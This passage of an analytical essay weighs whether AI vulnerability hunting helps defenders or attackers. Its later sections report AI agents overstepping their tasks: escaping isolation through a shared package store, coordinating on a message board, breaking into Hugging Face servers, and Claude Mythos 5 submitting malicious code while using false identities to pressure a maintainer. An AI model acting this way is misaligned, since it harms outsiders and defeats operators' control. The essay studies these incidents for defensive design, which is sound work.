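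The researchers conclude that the growth comes from the rapid use of known flaws rather than a "flood of new zero-days". The averages support this only narrowly, since about four of the seven additional exploited flaws a month were already public and three were zero-days. Google's later count of 22 zero-days in August suggests that the balance may be shifting towards zero-days.

Attacks on known flaws matter to this question because they start from information a defender has published. In February, attackers began exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent from Hacktron had found. Google saw one group using it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. Nothing suggests that any of them knew of the flaw before it was disclosed. For customers who had not patched by the fourth day, the defenders' discovery made things worse, at least for a while.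 Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 indicating that most users have little time to patch.

Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI found would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google's explanation is that people use AI to search sensitive software, so the gap reflects their choice of target more than what AI is good at finding.

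Other figures suggest that defenders benefit more. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher who thought in July that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. However, the number could also be this low if the danger was real and the patches arrived in time, and many of the flaws are so recent that attackers have had only a few months to exploit them.

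Published exploits have also increased more slowly than recorded flaws. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's team had reviewed over 17,800 public exploits and analyses by mid-August. That is about 40% ahead of the 2025 pace, while the number of recorded flaws roughly doubled. Much of what the team rejected contained no exploit code.

### Attacks that nobody counts

Every count of exploitation leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Charrier and colleagues found 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, but they say these are only the detected and disclosed cases. Fourteen of the 90 were in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and security appliances. The true number is probably higher because most of these devices cannot run software that detects intruders. The figures show no clear rise before 2026, but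 they cannot show whether attackers used AI to find flaws and exploited them unnoticed.

Official lists also miss attacks that people have detected. In November, VulnCheck and others published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for medical records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded over 1,000 attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws in 23 days, and that the first came a day after VulnCheck published its first batch. None of the eight was on the US government's list of exploited flaws. A flaw's absence from that list is therefore poor evidence that nobody is exploiting it. Because decoys are designed to attract attackers, these counts don't show how many clinics lost data.

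### A criminal exploit probably developed with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a criminal zero-day exploit that got past a second login check, but only for someone who already had a valid password. Several criminal groups had planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

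Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it does not think the model was its own Gemini. Its evidence is mostly the style of the code. The script had textbook formatting, many tutorial-style comments and an apparently invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked for help with the code. Google adds that the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which fuzzers tend to miss and language models are relatively good at noticing. People also notice such mistakes, so this does not rule out a human finder.

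The case also shows the defenders' advantage, because once Google had found the exploit, a single fix could make it useless to all the groups involved.

### The transition and the long run

The 2026 counts cover a period in which searching suddenly sped up but repair mostly did not. In the example with 1,000 flaws, attackers go from finding 10 a month to finding 25 as soon as both sides get faster tools, whether or not repair later catches up. Both optimists and pessimists should therefore expect exploitation to rise at this stage, so the rise does not show which of them is right about the following years.

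The number of repairs that reach users is more informative. If patches for open-source projects start to keep pace with reports, the present surge will look like part of clearing an old stock of flaws. If they stay near 12%, more searching will mostly give attackers better chances. Repeating the Linux experiment would also help. If a stronger model searched the repaired kernel and found only a few dozen flaws, that would be the first good sign that the stock was running down. Writing new code in memory-safe languages, which rule out mistakes like the image reader's, would slow the arrival of new flaws.

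Whether more searching favours defenders or attackers probably depends on the kind of software. A browser maker with its own engineers and automatic updates can fix a flaw on most users' machines within days of its discovery, so more searching should help its users fairly soon. A library maintained by a volunteer benefits only if someone pays for the hours of checking and testing. If a security camera's maker has gone out of business, each new discovery helps attackers until the owner unplugs the camera.

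## Whether an AI can defend without an attacker's knowledge

Counts of repairs and attacks treat an AI model as a tool that does whatever its user wants. But models now search for flaws for hours without supervision, so their operators also have to consider what a model might do that nobody asked for. Many people would assume that an AI working on defence is less of a risk than one working on attack. The argument against this assumption has four steps:

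1. An AI that hunts flaws for defenders must be able to find them.
2. It knows about each flaw before its operators do.
3. A defensive assignment therefore does not limit the harm it could do.
4. It needs as much trust as an AI with an offensive assignment.

Searching for vulnerabilities is the same work whether the purpose is defence or attack, so an agent that finds a missing check in an image reader has learned what an attacker would need. This is hard to dispute for an AI that searches, but some defences don't involve searching for vulnerabilities.

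An agent knows about a flaw before its operators do, sometimes by only a few minutes, though the gap can be months with a backlog as large as Project Glasswing's. However, a language model normally keeps nothing from one run to the next, so its findings stay in the operators' reports and logs unless it can leave a note for later runs. A flaw that the agent never reports is more worrying. Operators would struggle to notice the omission, because models often miss flaws in one run that they find in another. A second model from a different developer would catch some of these omissions.

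An agent that knows about a flaw may still be unable to do harm with it. To get passwords out of a website, it would have to build an exploit and reach a site that runs the old version. For each of nine flaws, Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models only a crash to start from, and neither model produced a working exploit. A defensive assignment may make an agent less likely to attempt an attack, but it doesn't reduce the agent's skill or cut its network connection, which the operators have to do separately.

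How much trust an AI needs therefore depends heavily on what it can access, and the same model may do both attack and defence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 for defensive work through Project Glasswing, without the filters built into Fable 5. A company testing the image reader by attacking it may give the testing agent only the finished program. The agent that repairs the reader then needs more trust than the one attacking it, because it gets the source code, a list of unfixed flaws and permission to change the program.

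### Defences that need no search for flaws

An engineer can protect the image reader without knowing about the missing check. One way is to write the image reader in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which normally checks every memory access while the program runs. Given the file that declares 60,000 bytes but carries ten, the program would stop when it tried to read the eleventh byte. An attacker could still crash the program, but could not read another visitor's password.

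The best evidence that this works on a large scale comes from Android, where Google has been writing more of the new code in Rust. Google (2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so their share didn't shrink just because other flaws became more common. Google published the 2025 figure about two months before the end of the year, but expected it to change little.

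Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android's security, estimates that its Rust code has a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. The exact ratio is uncertain because so few Rust flaws have been found. The protection is also incomplete, since programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks in marked parts of the code. *Rust in Android* describes a memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code that Google caught before release. Google withdrew Rust changes a quarter as often as other changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them, which matters because many projects have too few people to check and repair code.

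Nobody will rewrite most existing C code by hand. In 2024 DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR to translate C into Rust automatically. In principle, a translator needs no knowledge of individual flaws. But to check that the new program behaves like the old one, a careful engineer will run both on many unusual files. On the file with the false length, the old image reader draws stray memory and the new one stops. That difference reveals a flaw in the version that most people are still using. Skipping such tests would reveal less about flaws, but it would also leave engineers less sure that the translation works.

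Isolation limits what an intruder could gain from any flaws in a component. The website could start a separate copy of the image reader for each picture, with no network connection and no access to other visitors' data. The stray bytes would then contain nobody else's password. An engineer could design this knowing only that image readers often have flaws. But the barrier is also software and may have flaws of its own. It also can't keep data from a component that needs it, such as the one that checks passwords.

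Formal proof goes furthest, because it can show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Suppose the specification says that the loop may read only bytes that arrived with the picture, so `i` must always be less than `actual`. The loop itself guarantees that `i` is less than `stated`, and the repaired program rejects any file in which `stated` is greater than `actual`. Together these give

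i < stated ≤ actual

In the original program, nothing guarantees the second part, so the proof fails where the check is missing. Some tools also search for values that break the specification, and might report `stated` = 1 and `actual` = 0, which anyone could use to make a bad file. A failed proof can therefore give its user the same knowledge as a search for flaws, though it doesn't always mean that there is a flaw, since the tool may only need more help with the reasoning. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, met its specification, they found 144 bugs along the way.

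Memory-safe languages and formal proofs leave many flaws untouched. The cohttp library is written in OCaml, a memory-safe language, but a logic error still let outsiders read files they should not have seen. A proof would have ruled this out only if someone had thought to write the restriction into the specification. A website can still send one visitor's picture to another even if its image reader has been proven never to read outside its memory. Old code also stays in use for years on devices that will never get a rewritten version, so somebody still has to search it for flaws.

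Some AI systems can therefore defend software with little or none of an attacker's knowledge, but their users may still have to trust them a great deal. An AI that translates the whole image reader into Rust could add a new flaw anywhere in it without knowing the old ones.

### Separating the finder from the patcher

Another way to limit the risk is to split the work between two systems, one that only finds flaws and one that only writes patches, and to keep both off live networks. For the image reader, the first system would examine a copy of the code on an isolated machine and write a report. The second, on another machine, would use the report to write a new line of code, and an engineer would decide whether to ship it.

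This arrangement removes the most direct danger, because a finder with no network connection can't use the flaw against a website or send the details to anyone outside. The engineer can also limit each patcher to a single report, so that no patcher has the full list of unfixed flaws.

The patcher still learns most of what an attacker would want to know about that one flaw. It needs to know the cause, and it usually needs the proof of concept to test its repair. It also has the source code, so only its instructions keep it from looking for other flaws. The finder can still leave a flaw out of its report.

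An AI that writes patches can affect live systems without a network connection, because its patches go out to every user in the next version. The safeguard is the engineer who reads each patch, but errors are hard to catch. Many of Claude Code's patches for the flaws in DARPA's contest passed every automatic check and were still wrong. Those errors were presumably accidental, and a flaw that an AI added deliberately could be harder to spot.

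The practical needs of the work can also undermine the division. An agent often has to install other software packages to build and test a program. Operators who don't want to connect it to the internet may give it an internal package store, which many agents then share. OpenAI did this in 2026, and its agents used the store to get round their isolation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems in July. In the test, ExploitGym, a model proves its success by retrieving a secret code. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

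Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in the shared package store. They then used previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they combined login credentials found online with newly discovered flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private collections of code. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial models refused to help.

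Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted a separate review of the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret code for any task. But they had read a public description of the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

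Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and kept going. Another stopped because it had no permission, then resumed when a different agent wrote "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part, and one called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical". All of them were working on the same test, so the assignment alone doesn't explain why some joined in and others refused.

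OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 19 July, although one of its teams had seen agents using the internet and an earlier message board in late May. OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to the test. It later measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. It also found that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

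Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was investigating its own failure. METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts, too much to read by hand, so it relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it noted any omission important to its conclusions.

### The malicious code in the UK test

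Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

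In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that the margin between success and failure was small in several cases, and that the outcome depended on people being careful.

AISI had left internet access on and the developers' filters off, as was usual in such tests, so the model had not escaped from anything. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. This only partly explains the behaviour, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

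During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports a test of how much this belief mattered. The researchers took the notes the model was working from just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every run they observed, although when they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

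When the researchers also explicitly ordered the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The order worked much better than the information about harm, but not well enough to rely on.

The researchers next put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
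|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

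GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when an attack looked too difficult. Opus 5.5's result is also uncertain, because the newer Claude models suspected much more often that the researchers were testing their behaviour, which may be why they held back. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it might act differently on a real network.

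### How far an assigned purpose limits an agent

OpenAI and AISI ran their tests to find out how dangerous the models were, which is a defensive purpose. The agents had other targets, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face or the open-source project. Hundreds of agents went beyond the limits of the work despite that purpose.

This is still indirect evidence about defensive assignments. In both tests, agents were told to break into something, with the usual filters off, and some of the tasks were impossible. An agent reviewing the image reader's code has no such instruction and can finish by reporting that it found nothing. Other defensive tasks are harder to finish, such as getting a patch accepted by a maintainer who never replies. False identities would be as useful for that as they were for getting malicious code accepted.

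OpenAI's technical report includes some evidence from non-offensive work. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the online files it needed. It tried to reach the internet by breaking through the package store, but failed. Other agents succeeded later that month. Agents can therefore attack the systems around them without an offensive assignment, at least when something blocks their task. These cases come from a training process that rewarded some forms of cheating, so they are a poor guide to how often a finished product would do this.

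Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides contrary evidence. The company had found four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems, all during cybersecurity tests mistakenly connected to the internet. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to security, and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such behaviour is rare outside offensive tests. But the scan first looked for signs of internet access, so it could not find an agent that would have attacked someone if it had been connected.

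A more direct experiment would give one model two versions of an impossible task, one to exploit a flaw and one to repair it, with the same tools and the same opportunities to attack outsiders. If the repair version produced far fewer attacks, that would partly justify the trust people place in defensive assignments. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity challenges, and they warn that their results may not apply elsewhere.

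The effect of ChatGPT's normal instructions and software gives some reason for optimism, since defenders mostly use finished products with similar safeguards. But a 100-fold drop may not be enough for someone who runs many agents. If one agent in ten would attack something outside its task, the drop would reduce that to one in a thousand, and a company that runs a thousand agents every night should still expect about one attack a night.

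AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The image reader's maker could apply the same rule to its defensive agents by giving each one its own copy of the code, its own package store and no internet access, and by having an engineer read every patch before release. The agents would then have few ways to misuse the flaws they find. The engineer's attention would remain the main protection against a bad patch, as the maintainer's was in the UK test.
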